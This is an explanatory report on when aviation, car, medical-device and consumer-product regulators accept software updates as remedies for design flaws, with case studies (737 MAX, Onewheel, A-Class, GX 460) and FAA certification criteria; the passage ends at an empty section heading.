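# When regulators accept software patches as remedies for safety-critical design flaws

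## Background: design flaws, remedies and the regulators that decide

A software remedy is a change to a product's code that its maker offers to a safety regulator to correct a safety defect. The alternative is usually a physical change to the product. If a machine handles dangerously, for example, the maker can alter its structure or its code, and altering the code is nearly always cheaper. Regulators of aircraft, cars, medical devices and consumer goods work under quite different laws, but all must judge whether the cheaper change is good enough.

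The Onewheel, an electric skateboard with a single wheel, illustrates the choice between changing a product's structure and changing its software. A motor keeps the rider level, but the board can stop balancing if the rider exceeds the motor's limits, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) explained in *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023). The Commission and the maker, Future Motion, recalled 300,000 boards after dozens of incident reports, which included four deaths. A stronger motor or some way of catching the board's nose would have been a structural change. Future Motion instead changed the firmware and left the motor as it was. A trade report, *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards*, says the update gave newer boards a warning buzz that the rider feels and hears near the board's limits,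 on a low battery or in an error state. Owners of the two oldest models got no update, but they could dispose of the board and claim a pro-rated refund as store credit.

The Onewheel has a design flaw, a hazard that comes from how the maker designed the product and is therefore present in every unit. A manufacturing fault, such as a bad weld, comes from how an individual unit was made. US road-safety recalls cover both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, traces recalls to breaches of a federal standard or to defects in design, manufacture or performance. A maker can replace a bad batch with good units, but when every unit has the flaw, the remedy requires redesigning the hardware or software.

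Developers of AI models face the same question. A model has no physical structure, such as an airframe, to alter, so almost every correction they make after deployment is a software change, whether by retraining, new instructions or a filter.

### Interim and final action

Regulators often act before a finished remedy exists. An interim action lowers the risk while the manufacturer works on a permanent correction, and a final action is the correction that the regulator accepts as resolving the unsafe condition. For example, before the Onewheel recall, CPSC urged owners to stop using every model, which protected those who complied but did not change the boards themselves.

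In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered only a new procedure for Boeing 737 MAX pilots to follow if the tail began trimming the nose down by itself. Two years later the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required new flight-control software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft.

A carmaker with no remedy ready within 60 days must write to owners twice, once about the defect and again when the fix is available, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Under section 30120 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, if the recall notice describes a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk, a rental company may make the alteration and keep renting the car, but it may not sell it. Once the permanent remedy is available, the company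 must have the car fixed before renting it again.

Software blurs the line between temporary and permanent remedies. A warning letter is easy to tell from a new part, but a stopgap patch and a permanent one can be the same kind of file, delivered the same way. A stopgap that seems to work also leaves little pressure to produce anything better. It therefore helps if the regulator states whether it has accepted a patch as a temporary or a permanent remedy.

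### Aircraft: approval before use

The FAA's power to order fixes rests on Part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness Directives* (2002). An airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable rule for an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The FAA issues one when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. This test suits design flaws because every aircraft built to a flawed design shares the flaw. The directive sets out inspections, operating limits and corrective work, and an operator who has not complied breaks the law on each flight.

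Under Part 39, anyone may propose an alternative to the fix or deadline in an airworthiness directive if it provides an acceptable level of safety, but the responsible FAA manager must approve it before it is used. An operator that has already altered the affected part must still comply with the directive, and must ask the FAA to approve another method if the alteration interferes with the required work. If the manufacturer's service instructions conflict with the directive, the directive prevails.

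Regulators treat a software remedy the same way as a new bracket or wire. For the 737 MAX, the FAA approved the replacement software, published its proposed directive and received about 230 public submissions. It also tested the pilot procedures and training with the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own authority over aircraft in its member states, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide must satisfy more than one regulator.

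### Cars: the maker chooses, and the regulator may object later

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA neither certifies nor approves them. Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must notify NHTSA and the owners. NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, can also find a defect after hearing the maker's arguments and then order a recall.

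Section 30120 of the U.S. Code requires the maker to repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation, and lets the maker choose among these remedies. The remedy is free to the owner unless the vehicle was first sold more than 15 years before the recall. An identical replacement would have the same design flaw and refunds are expensive, so in practice the maker repairs the vehicle, and a software update counts as a repair.

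Honigman's *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, a guide from a law firm that advises the car industry, states that NHTSA does not approve recall remedies. The maker files a report, including its planned fix, within five working days of finding the defect, and NHTSA staff check the report for completeness. A 2018 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*, found that staff generally did not question a maker's chosen remedy unless they had some reason to think it inadequate. Agency policy called for engineers to help review remedies in recalls that grew out of an investigation, but an engineering manager told the auditors that the engineers and recall staff rarely coordinated.

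NHTSA and the FAA review remedies differently partly because of scale. In 2019 NHTSA's defects office, with a staff of just over 90, processed 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles. It could not have examined each remedy the way the FAA examined the 737 MAX software.

The agency can instead challenge a remedy later by opening a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy or scope was adequate. It does this when owners of repaired cars report the same failure or when its own staff doubt that the repair deals with the hazard. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not prevent misuse, and it sent out an update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests.

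What NHTSA can order once it decides that a fix has failed is not fully settled. According to Honigman, the agency cannot dictate a different repair and can only order the maker to replace the vehicles or buy them back. It has begun that process only where a maker had done almost nothing for a long time. Section 30120 reads more broadly. If a hearing shows that the maker has not reasonably met its duty to remedy, the Secretary must order "specified action" to meet it. Makers seldom take a dispute that far, because NHTSA will usually let them recall the same vehicles again for a different repair.

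### Medical devices and consumer products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) falls between these two. It resembles the FAA in that many medical devices need its clearance or approval before sale. But once a device is in use, the maker can usually start correcting it without waiting for permission, unless the change needs a new application.

The governing rule is Part 806 of title 21 of the federal regulations. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that a correction includes repairing, modifying or adjusting a device without physically moving it elsewhere. A software update on a hospital ward fits this description well. If the correction is meant to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation that may present one, the maker must report it within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA reviews the recall strategy, can recommend changes, and decides when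 the recall is over. If a maker will not act and the device would probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the maker to stop distribution and later extend the order to a recall, though it rarely needs to.

A maker need not report an update that improves a device's performance without reducing a risk to health, so the maker decides, at least at first, whether the regulator hears about an update. The same difficulty has come up with cars. In the Autopilot query, NHTSA noted that Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same safety concerns, and said it would consider why Tesla had left them out.

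The CPSC covers most other goods and does not generally approve them before sale. Under section 2064 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must tell the Commission immediately when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. After a hearing, the Commission can order repair, replacement or refund. Until 2008 the company chose among these remedies, much as carmakers still do, but Congress then gave that choice to the Commission.

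The company must also submit an action plan for approval. The Commission can amend the plan if it does not work, and can revoke its approval if the company fails to carry it out, after which the company may no longer distribute the product. When judging whether a plan is effective or appropriate, the Commission must consider whether the repair changes what the product is meant to do. This matters especially for software, because the easiest way to make a machine safer in code is often to make it do less. CPSC therefore has more formal control over a remedy than NHTSA does. But it needs commissioners to use that control, and it regained its quorum only in September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

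### Why makers like software remedies and critics do not

Manufacturers favor software remedies for their cost, speed and reach, and a regulator can share at least the last two reasons. Future Motion promised its update for the newest Onewheel within a week and for three other models within six weeks. By contrast, the airbags that the Japanese supplier Takata sold to much of the car industry had inflators with a design defect that could spray metal fragments at occupants. Software could not fix this, so every car needed a new part, and by January 2018 the recalls covered an estimated 37 million US vehicles. When such a recall is too slow and lives are at risk, section 30120 lets the Secretary make the manufacturer speed it up by finding more parts suppliers or repair shops. A software update needs no new parts, and an over-the-air update needs no repair shop either.

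The best argument for software patches may be their reach. Federal law requires makers to offer a remedy, but owners don't have to accept it. DOT OIG found that makers reported remedying between 60 and 70 percent of recalled vehicles from 2012 to 2016, and that NHTSA had not verified those figures. An update that installs itself should reach far more vehicles, but some updates still depend partly on the owner. Tesla told NHTSA that part of the Autopilot remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could readily reverse that part.

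Critics reply that the hazard is still in the product. Safety engineers have long held that designers should eliminate a hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. By that standard the Onewheel's buzz is a weak remedy, however quickly it arrived. Protective software can also stop working, or act when it should not. In the 737 MAX proceeding, the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 were among the commenters who raised basic objections to the design of MCAS, the automatic function whose repeated nose-down commands had prompted the directive. Several commenters wanted it removed. The FAA answered that under its rules, automatic systems can help an aircraft meet handling requirements. It also said that the aircraft could still fly and land safely with MCAS inoperative, and that most failures of the new version would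 switch it off.

A software patch saves the manufacturer the cost of a redesign and leaves the user with any remaining risk. Under US road law, the manufacturer also chooses the remedy. That is a reason to scrutinize software remedies, but hardly a reason to refuse them all, because a perfect hardware fix that a third of owners never get may well leave more people in danger than a decent patch that reaches nearly everyone.

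How well a software patch remedies a design flaw depends largely on what the product does when the code fails. The FAA's case for the 737 MAX relied on pilots still being able to land the aircraft without MCAS. If the warning buzz on an updated Onewheel fails, the rider faces the same hazard that led Future Motion to recall the board.

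## How software can correct a stability or control flaw

Software can command only parts that already move, such as an aircraft's elevator or a car's brakes. It cannot move a wing or widen an axle, but by adjusting the moving parts many times a second, it can often make a machine handle as if it had a different shape. The mathematics is simplest for an aircraft's pitch, the up-and-down motion of its nose.

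### Static stability and feedback

An aircraft is statically stable in pitch if, after a gust pushes its nose up, the airflow over the wing and tail tends to bring the nose back. If the airflow tends to push the nose further up, the aircraft is unstable and will keep pitching, faster and faster, until the pilot steps in. Static stability describes only this first tendency. A statically stable aircraft can still overshoot further on each swing, and it is dynamically stable only if the swings die away.

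Engineers express static stability as the slope Cmα, the change in the pitching-moment coefficient (Cm) for each unit of angle of attack (α). The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, measured here from the angle at which the aircraft flies in balance. Cm measures the turning effect on the aircraft, and a positive value raises the nose. In a stable aircraft Cmα is negative, because a larger angle produces a nose-down moment. The slope depends largely on where the weight sits and how big the tail is, so engineers can correct it structurally by shifting the weight or enlarging the tail.

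The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, also produces a pitching moment. Let δ be its deflection, positive when its trailing edge moves down, which lifts the tail and lowers the nose. Then Cmδ, the change in Cm for each unit of elevator, is negative too, and the total is

Cm = Cmα·α + Cmδ·δ

Now let a computer read α from a vane on the fuselage and move the elevator in proportion, so that δ = Kα. The programmer chooses K, the gain. Substituting gives

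Cm = (Cmα + K·Cmδ)·α

The aircraft now behaves as though the whole bracket were its natural slope. For example, if Cmα = +0.1, which is unstable, Cmδ = −1.2 and K = 0.5, the effective slope is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.5, which is comfortably stable. If a gust raises the angle of attack by 2°, the computer moves the elevator by 1°, producing a nose-down effect six times the bare airframe's nose-up effect. The nose comes back down, and the pilot may never notice the design flaw.

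This is augmentation, automatic control that supplies stability or handling the bare machine lacks. It doesn't change the bare-airframe behavior, which is how the aircraft handles with the augmentation switched off, so Cmα is still +0.1.

The aircraft's stability now also depends on the vane. Suppose the vane is bent, so that it still turns with the airflow but always reads 20° too high. The computer then adds K × 20°, or 10°, of unwanted elevator. The effective slope is still −0.5, so by the formula the aircraft remains stable, but around the wrong angle, because the moments balance only at α = −24°. No real wing follows a straight-line formula that far, but the formula is right that the computer pushes the nose down hard and resists anything that lifts it. A larger K would have made the aircraft more stable with a working vane, but it would also have increased the unwanted elevator from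 a bent one.

The actuator, the device that moves the elevator, also limits what the software can correct. If the computer can move the elevator only 2° either way, it reaches that limit when the disturbance reaches 4°. Beyond 4°, the slope returns to +0.1 and the restoring moment shrinks with every further degree. The moment reaches zero at 24°, and past that angle the nose diverges as it would have without the software.

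A designer may still want a low limit. With a 2° cap, the faulty vane could cause only 2° of unwanted elevator movement, which a pilot could overcome much more easily than 10°. However, the software would also help less in a severe gust.

A software correction can also be late or poorly tuned. A computer that reacts late may push the nose down when the nose is already dropping, and so worsen an oscillation. Both Cmα and Cmδ vary with flight conditions, so a gain that suits one speed and altitude may work poorly at another. A test flight in calm air at a single speed would therefore be weak evidence that the fix works.

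### Loss and erroneous operation

A protective function can fail by no longer working (loss) or by acting when it should not (erroneous operation). In the example, loss returns the slope to +0.1, and the aircraft slowly wanders away from its angle, which is tiring for the pilot but perhaps manageable. Erroneous operation applies 10° of unwanted elevator, which can make the aircraft more dangerous than it was without the software.

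A system that stops working and a system that acts on a false reading need separate tests, because switching the system off in flight shows only the effects of losing it.

Designers can turn most erroneous operation into loss of the function by having a computer compare two angle-of-attack vanes and shut the function down when they disagree. This works well if people can handle the machine without that function, which was part of the FAA's reasoning about MCAS. An aircraft too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided instead needs enough spare sensors and computers to keep the function running after one of them fails.

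### Four kinds of software remedy

Software can address a design flaw in ways other than adding stability. Some remedies limit how people may operate the machine, for example by capping its speed or, as Tesla tried to do with its Autopilot update, by making a function harder to misuse. Others protect a weak part from the conditions that break it, as Tesla did with an update for power-steering circuit boards that excess voltage could damage. Others only detect a fault or an approaching limit and warn the user, like the Onewheel's buzz or the alerts that carmakers have added for failing hardware.

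Each of them can fail by loss or by erroneous operation, with different results:

| What the software does | If it stops working | If it acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies missing stability | The machine handles as badly as the bare design | Controls or brakes move against the user's wishes |
| Limits operation | The user can get into the dangerous condition again | The machine withholds speed or control that the user needs |
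| Protects a weak part | The part meets the damaging conditions again | The machine gives up some function to protect a part that was in no danger |
| Detects a fault and warns | The user gets no warning | False alarms, which people learn to ignore |

Warnings are the weakest protection, since somebody must notice the alert, understand it and have time to respond. They seem cautious because a false warning usually does less immediate harm than a false elevator command. Software that supplies stability requires no action from the user and works in a fraction of a second, but it needs direct command of the controls, so it can also cause an accident.

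### Electronic stability control in cars

Electronic stability control corrects a car's yaw, its rotation about a vertical axis, much as the elevator computer corrects pitch. The legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) uses the same vocabulary, describing a system that "augments vehicle directional stability" by adjusting the brakes on individual wheels to create a correcting yaw moment. The system must also be closed-loop, meaning the computer keeps measuring the car's response and adjusting the brakes accordingly.

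The computer uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how quickly the driver wants the car to rotate, and a gyroscope measures how quickly it is actually rotating. If the rear tires slide outward, the car rotates faster than the driver intends, which is called oversteer. The computer then brakes the outer front wheel, and the drag on that side twists the car back out of the turn. If the front tires slide, the car rotates too slowly and runs wide, which is called understeer. The computer then brakes the inner rear wheel to pull the nose into the turn. A braking force of 3,000 newtons at a wheel 0.75 meters from the car's centerline produces a substantial yaw moment of 2,250 newton-meters. The system can also cut engine power.

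Electronic stability control works by braking, so it is limited by the tires' grip on the road. A car that enters a bend far too fast will leave its lane whatever the computer does, much as an aircraft's elevator reaches the end of its travel in a large gust.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made stability control compulsory on new light vehicles in the US. The regulator estimated that, in single-vehicle crashes, the technology could prevent 56 percent of fatal rollovers in passenger cars and 74 percent in light trucks and vans. These are estimates of potential, but they are serious evidence against the view that only a new shape can fix a tall vehicle.

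### The Mercedes A-Class, 1997

On October 21, 1997, a new Mercedes A-Class tipped over when the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* tested it in a swerve meant to simulate avoiding a moose, according to Mercedes-Benz's *The test that changed everything*. The law did not require cars to pass this test. Motoring clubs and magazines in northern Europe ran several versions of it, according to Automotive News Europe's *Autos must pass many moose tests* (1997), and a Skoda had overturned in a similar Swedish test about 20 years earlier.

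Mercedes first denied there was a problem. After independent tests confirmed it, The Charlotte Post (1997) reported, the company offered to refit the 2,600 cars already on European roads with stability control. Soon afterward, it also stopped deliveries for three months to redesign the chassis.

The pressure on Mercedes came from the press and customers, not from a regulator's order. Juergen Hubbert, then head of Mercedes cars, said in an interview that nothing else in his time there had been comparable (Automotive News Europe, *Mercedes A class moose test crisis recalled*, 2017).

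Mercedes made both electronic and mechanical changes. The Los Angeles Times (1997) listed a repositioned chassis, retuned shock absorbers and springs, new rear-axle stabilizers and different tires. Stability control, which Mercedes had planned to sell as an option for about $875, became standard. Daimler, the parent company, cut production from a planned 800 cars a day to 200 while it worked on the changes, and put the cost of the re-engineering at about $175 million. According to The Auto Channel (2022), which carried the company's later account, Mercedes also lowered the body and replaced the 175-millimeter-wide tires with lower-profile 195-millimeter ones. It converted 18,000 cars free of charge, compared with the 2,600 in the early press report. The larger figure may include cars that had reached dealers but not buyers.

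Lowering a car's body raises the sideways acceleration needed to tip it, while stability control leaves that threshold unchanged and is meant to keep the car from reaching it. On a flat road, a rigid car tips when its sideways acceleration, in multiples of gravity, exceeds t/(2h), where t is the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its center of gravity. If t is 1.5 meters and h is 0.6 meters, the threshold is 1.25 g. Lowering the center of gravity by three centimeters raises it to about 1.32 g, whether or not the electronics work. Real cars tip at lower accelerations because the body leans on its springs.

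The Independent's *The first faltering steps of the Baby Benz* argued that the "fixes" were still largely superficial, because a tall car on a small footprint remains more likely to roll than a normal saloon. It also said that withdrawing the car was probably an overreaction. The article was right about the geometry, but whether the revised car was safe enough also depends on how often drivers would reach the point of rolling over with the new equipment fitted.

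In January 1998 Mercedes invited more than 450 journalists to tests at a proving ground in Mireval, France. *Analysis of driver-vehicle interactions in an evasive manoeuvre* describes the data collected there. Instruments in five cars recorded the driver's steering and pedal inputs, the car's sideways acceleration and yaw rate, and the stability control's interventions. Researchers compared more than 2,000 runs by over 400 journalists and experts with 131 by ordinary drivers. The comparison matters because a professional tester on a closed track may steer quite differently from a frightened driver on the road.

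According to Top Gear, most of the journalists were trying to tip the car onto two wheels or roll it over. That made them better testers than the manufacturer's own staff, who did not want the car to fail. But the journalists could not turn off the revised car's stability control, so they could only test the chassis and electronics together. They could not find out how the new chassis would behave if the electronics failed.

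### The Lexus GX 460, 2010

The A-Class needed new equipment as well as new software. The Lexus GX 460, a tall SUV, already had stability control when it went on sale, so its maker, Toyota, could correct the flaw just by reprogramming that system.

The demand again came from a magazine, the American product-testing publication Consumer Reports (2010). It tests how a car reacts when the driver enters a turn too fast and suddenly lifts off the accelerator. The rear of the Lexus GX 460 slid out until the car was almost sideways before the stability control caught it. All four engineers who ran the test got the same result, and so did a second car that the magazine rented from Lexus. None of the other SUVs it had tested in recent years, including a Toyota built on the same platform, had slid so far. The magazine knew of no injuries, but it told readers not to buy the car because a tall vehicle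 that slides sideways into a curb can roll over.

Lexus said it was mystified, and stopped selling the GX 460. Thomas (2010), in *NHTSA Responds to Lexus GX 460 Report*, quoted the regulator as saying that it was also testing the vehicle and that stability control should prevent such a slide.

Toyota's engineers soon reproduced the slide. According to Toyota's *Defect Information Report* (2010), they drove at 60 mph into a corner with a radius of about 200 feet, held that speed for the first third of the corner and then lifted off the accelerator without braking. Cornering that tightly at 60 mph takes about 1.2 g of sideways acceleration, more than an SUV's tires can normally supply, so some sliding was unavoidable. The danger depended on which end slid. If the front slides, the car runs wide but keeps pointing roughly forward, whereas a sliding rear can turn the car broadside to a curb.

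Toyota traced the problem to the car's suspension, which produced only a gentle yaw rate as the rear tires began to slip. The stability control therefore braked too little at the start, when braking would have helped most. The sensors worked, but the program's response did not suit the vehicle, as if someone had set K too low in the aircraft example.

Several physical features contributed to the slide. Toyota's *TMC Announces Remedy for Vehicle Stability Control in Lexus GX 460* (2010) notes that the fuel tank and other heavy components sat on the left, as does the driver of a left-hand-drive car, and that the problem arose with certain tires and the vehicle's suspension, in sharp turns or fast right-hand curves. It involved about 34,000 vehicles worldwide, including a related Land Cruiser. Toyota changed only the program, though in principle it could have changed the tires, the springs or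 the weight distribution. It promised that the risk of such a slide would be "reduced".

Toyota said the GX 460 had also met every requirement of the federal stability-control standard and passed the company's own handling tests. The standard includes a driving test as well as a definition of stability control, yet two cars that Toyota considered compliant had gone nearly sideways on a magazine's track. Passing one maneuver is therefore weak evidence of how a vehicle will handle a different one.

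NHTSA had a small formal role in the remedy. In its acknowledgment of the recall, *Vehicle Stability Control* (2010), the agency said that the report appeared to contain the required information, asked for a draft of the owner letter and set a schedule of six quarterly progress reports. The acknowledgment does not assess whether the new program would work.

Consumer Reports made that assessment. The update reached dealers at the end of April, about three weeks after the magazine first contacted Toyota, and by early May Lexus estimated that 75 percent of the cars had it, Automotive Fleet reported. The magazine took the car it had bought anonymously to the dealer for the update, which took about an hour and a half, and then repeated its full set of emergency handling tests. The stability control now activated earlier, and the rear no longer slid out, Consumer Reports (2010) found. The car understeered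 instead, which is more predictable and less likely to end in a rollover. The magazine withdrew its warning on May 7.

The retest is good evidence for the fix because an independent tester repeated the maneuver that had exposed the flaw, on the same car, and then checked the rest of its handling for side effects. The second check mattered because a system that brakes sooner has more chances to brake when it shouldn't. The retest did not cover loss of stability control. The GX 460's weight, tires and suspension are unchanged, and with stability control off it has no electronic help in the same corner.

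In 2022 Toyota recalled 458,110 newer vehicles because a software error could leave stability control off the next time the car started if the driver had switched it off. The remedy was another software update, which Toyota had applied to 444,137 of the vehicles by April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V239* (2026).

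## The criteria for accepting software in place of a design change

Consumer Reports judged the reprogrammed GX 460 by driving it again. An aviation authority has to decide whether to accept new software before airlines fly with it, and has to account for failures that a test flight is unlikely to show. Aviation rules are therefore far more detailed about what a manufacturer must prove than the rules for cars or consumer goods.

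### Could the maker have designed the hazard out?

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. The best-known order of precedence is in the US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). Designers should first look for a design or material that eliminates the hazard. If they can't find one, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective features, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

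A software remedy's place in this order depends on what it does. A program that supplies missing stability is a protective feature, while the Onewheel's buzz is a warning, which ranks one step lower. If the hazard returns when the code fails, the maker has reduced the risk without eliminating the hazard. This applies even to a speed cap, which a maker might describe as a design change because the machine can no longer reach the dangerous speed.

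The military standard does not forbid software remedies. According to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a guide to US defense purchasing, the goal is always to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible, designers must reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a shorter order of preference: safe design and manufacture, then protective measures, then safety information and training for users. It does not forbid software remedies either, but makers must check whether each measure creates new hazards. For software, that includes hazards from working incorrectly as well as from not working at all. Under either standard, a maker should consider a better design before settling for a warning.

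When regulators allow for cost, a maker that finds a design flaw after its product is in use can more easily argue that a structural change is impractical. Enlarging a tail, for example, is cheap at the drawing stage but very expensive once 500 aircraft have been built. A regulator that accepts the argument too readily rewards the maker for not looking for the flaw earlier.

The FAA's design rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer use stability augmentation to meet the handling requirements without proving that it could not have changed the airframe instead. Section 25.672 of title 14 applies to aircraft that need augmentation to meet those requirements, and it mainly covers what happens when the augmentation fails.

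### The machine with its software off

The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) gives the text of section 25.672, which dates from 1970. If a failure could be unsafe when the pilot is unaware of it, the aircraft must give a warning that the pilot will notice without looking for it. The pilot must be able to begin countering the failure without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way.

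The manufacturer must also show what the aircraft can do after any single failure of the system:

- The pilot can control it safely, even if the failure happens at the worst speed or altitude within the approved limits.
- It still meets the normal requirements for control and maneuvering within a practical range of conditions, which the flight manual describes.
- Its trim, stability and stall behavior remain good enough for continued safe flight and landing.

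Without augmentation, the aircraft may therefore handle worse than the rules normally allow. In the earlier pitch example, an unstable slope of +0.1 could be acceptable if ordinary pilots can hold the nose steady until they land. The manufacturer has to show this with the augmentation off. The journalists who tested the revised A-Class could not test the car with its stability system off.

Section 25.672 refers to single failures, so an aircraft that nobody could fly without software can comply if it has enough spare sensors and computers. Section 25.671, which covers flight controls generally, requires the aircraft to survive any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. The manufacturer of such an aircraft must therefore show that losing the software entirely is extremely improbable.

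### How often the software may fail

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) states that section 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, does not cover an aircraft's own handling but does cover any system on which the handling depends. Software that corrects an airframe flaw therefore falls under this rule.

The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives approximate upper limits as averages per flight hour:

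| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose an airline fleet has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of three million hours. If losing a function is classified as major, the limit is about 30 losses a year across the fleet, compared with about one in 333 years if the loss is classified as catastrophic. The first limit is 10,000 times looser than the second. Which one applies, and therefore how reliable the software must be, depends entirely on how the aircraft handles without the function.

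A partial hardware change can be worthwhile even if it does not eliminate the flaw. A slightly larger tail, for example, might leave the aircraft unstable but manageable, so that losing the software would be a major failure rather than a catastrophic one.

The manufacturer has to classify malfunction as well as loss of function, since the guidance counts both as failures. Losing the elevator function in the pitch example might be major, while 10° of unwanted elevator from a bent vane might be catastrophic. The manufacturer would then have to meet 10⁻⁵ for loss and 10⁻⁹ for erroneous operation of the same function. The 2° cap on elevator movement could make erroneous operation less severe and so loosen the 10⁻⁹ limit.

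No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If a false reading could be catastrophic, a function that relies on one vane breaks this rule even if the vane is highly reliable. The FAA also generally rejects a single failure that would be catastrophic in combination with some operating condition, unless that condition is extremely remote, so the manufacturer cannot easily argue that the function matters only in bad weather.

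The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

A modern aircraft may have more than 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, so the derivation of the 10⁻⁹ limit is shaky. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat them as a complete test. Meeting 10⁻⁹ in a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

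### What the 2024 revision changed

LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* reproduces the older rule, which had only two grades of failure. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be extremely improbable, and those that would reduce the capability of the aircraft or crew had to be improbable. The FAA's revision, in force since September 26, 2024, wrote the three grades and the ban on catastrophic single failures into the rule itself. It also covered latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur.

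Latent failures matter for software remedies because a safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. If the computer's comparison of the two vanes has silently failed, for example, a bent vane can move the elevator again. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk once one hidden failure has occurred is no more than remote (about 10⁻⁵ per hour), and that the chance of the hidden failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

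If the vanes give a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the comparison has already failed must be no more than 1 in 10,000, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. If the comparison fails once in a million hours, something must check it at least every 100 flight hours. A self-test at each start-up would easily meet that requirement, and the FAA prefers automatic checks to scheduled maintenance.

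The revision also explicitly allows software to replace some structural strength. Some aircraft have systems that move the control surfaces to reduce gust loads on the wing, which can allow a lighter wing. Under the new section 25.302, the strength required after such a system fails depends on how likely the failure is and how long the aircraft spends in that state. If the system fails more than once in 1,000 flight hours, the structure must carry the resulting loads with a safety factor of 1.5, so an unreliable system allows little or no reduction in structural weight.

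### Why software gets levels of rigor and not a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps until they wear out. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from release and causes a failure whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. Any measured failure rate would therefore depend on how often the test produced those inputs. The test would also have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

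The FAA says that engineers may be unable to test every case in a complex system, either because they cannot identify every state the system can enter or because there are too many tests to run. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. This work must be more rigorous when the effects of loss or malfunction are more severe.

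The FAA recognizes an industry standard, DO-178C, which divides airborne software into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from catastrophic (Level A) through hazardous (B), major (C), and minor (D) to no effect on safety (E). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D, and people other than the developers must check more of the work than at lower levels.

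The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. For example, a function might act only if the vanes agree, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At Level C, the tests must run every line at least once, so one test with all three conditions true could be enough for this decision. At Level B, the tests must also include a case in which the function stays off. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

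The car and medical-device industries have similar schemes in ISO 26262 and IEC 62304. The US military also treats software separately. A tutorial hosted by NDIA, the US defense industry's association, quotes the MIL-STD-882E requirement to judge software by how severe the possible harm is and how much control the software has over the hardware. Another NDIA presentation quotes a defense handbook's instruction to assign a software error a probability of 1 unless analysis or assurance supports a lower figure. This is a useful default for a regulator because it requires the maker to show whether people would be safe if the code always failed.

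An assurance level describes how carefully people developed and checked a program. It does not mean that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, although readers of a safety analysis can easily take it that way. Careful developers can also correctly implement the wrong requirements. For example, testing the GX 460's stability program against its specification would not necessarily have shown that it was unsuited to the vehicle. Development assurance is supposed to include checking that the requirements are right, but that check depends heavily on the engineers' judgment.

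Adding computers does little to protect against a programming error if they all run the same program. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and failures caused by the same bug are not independent.

### Does safety depend on a person reacting in time?

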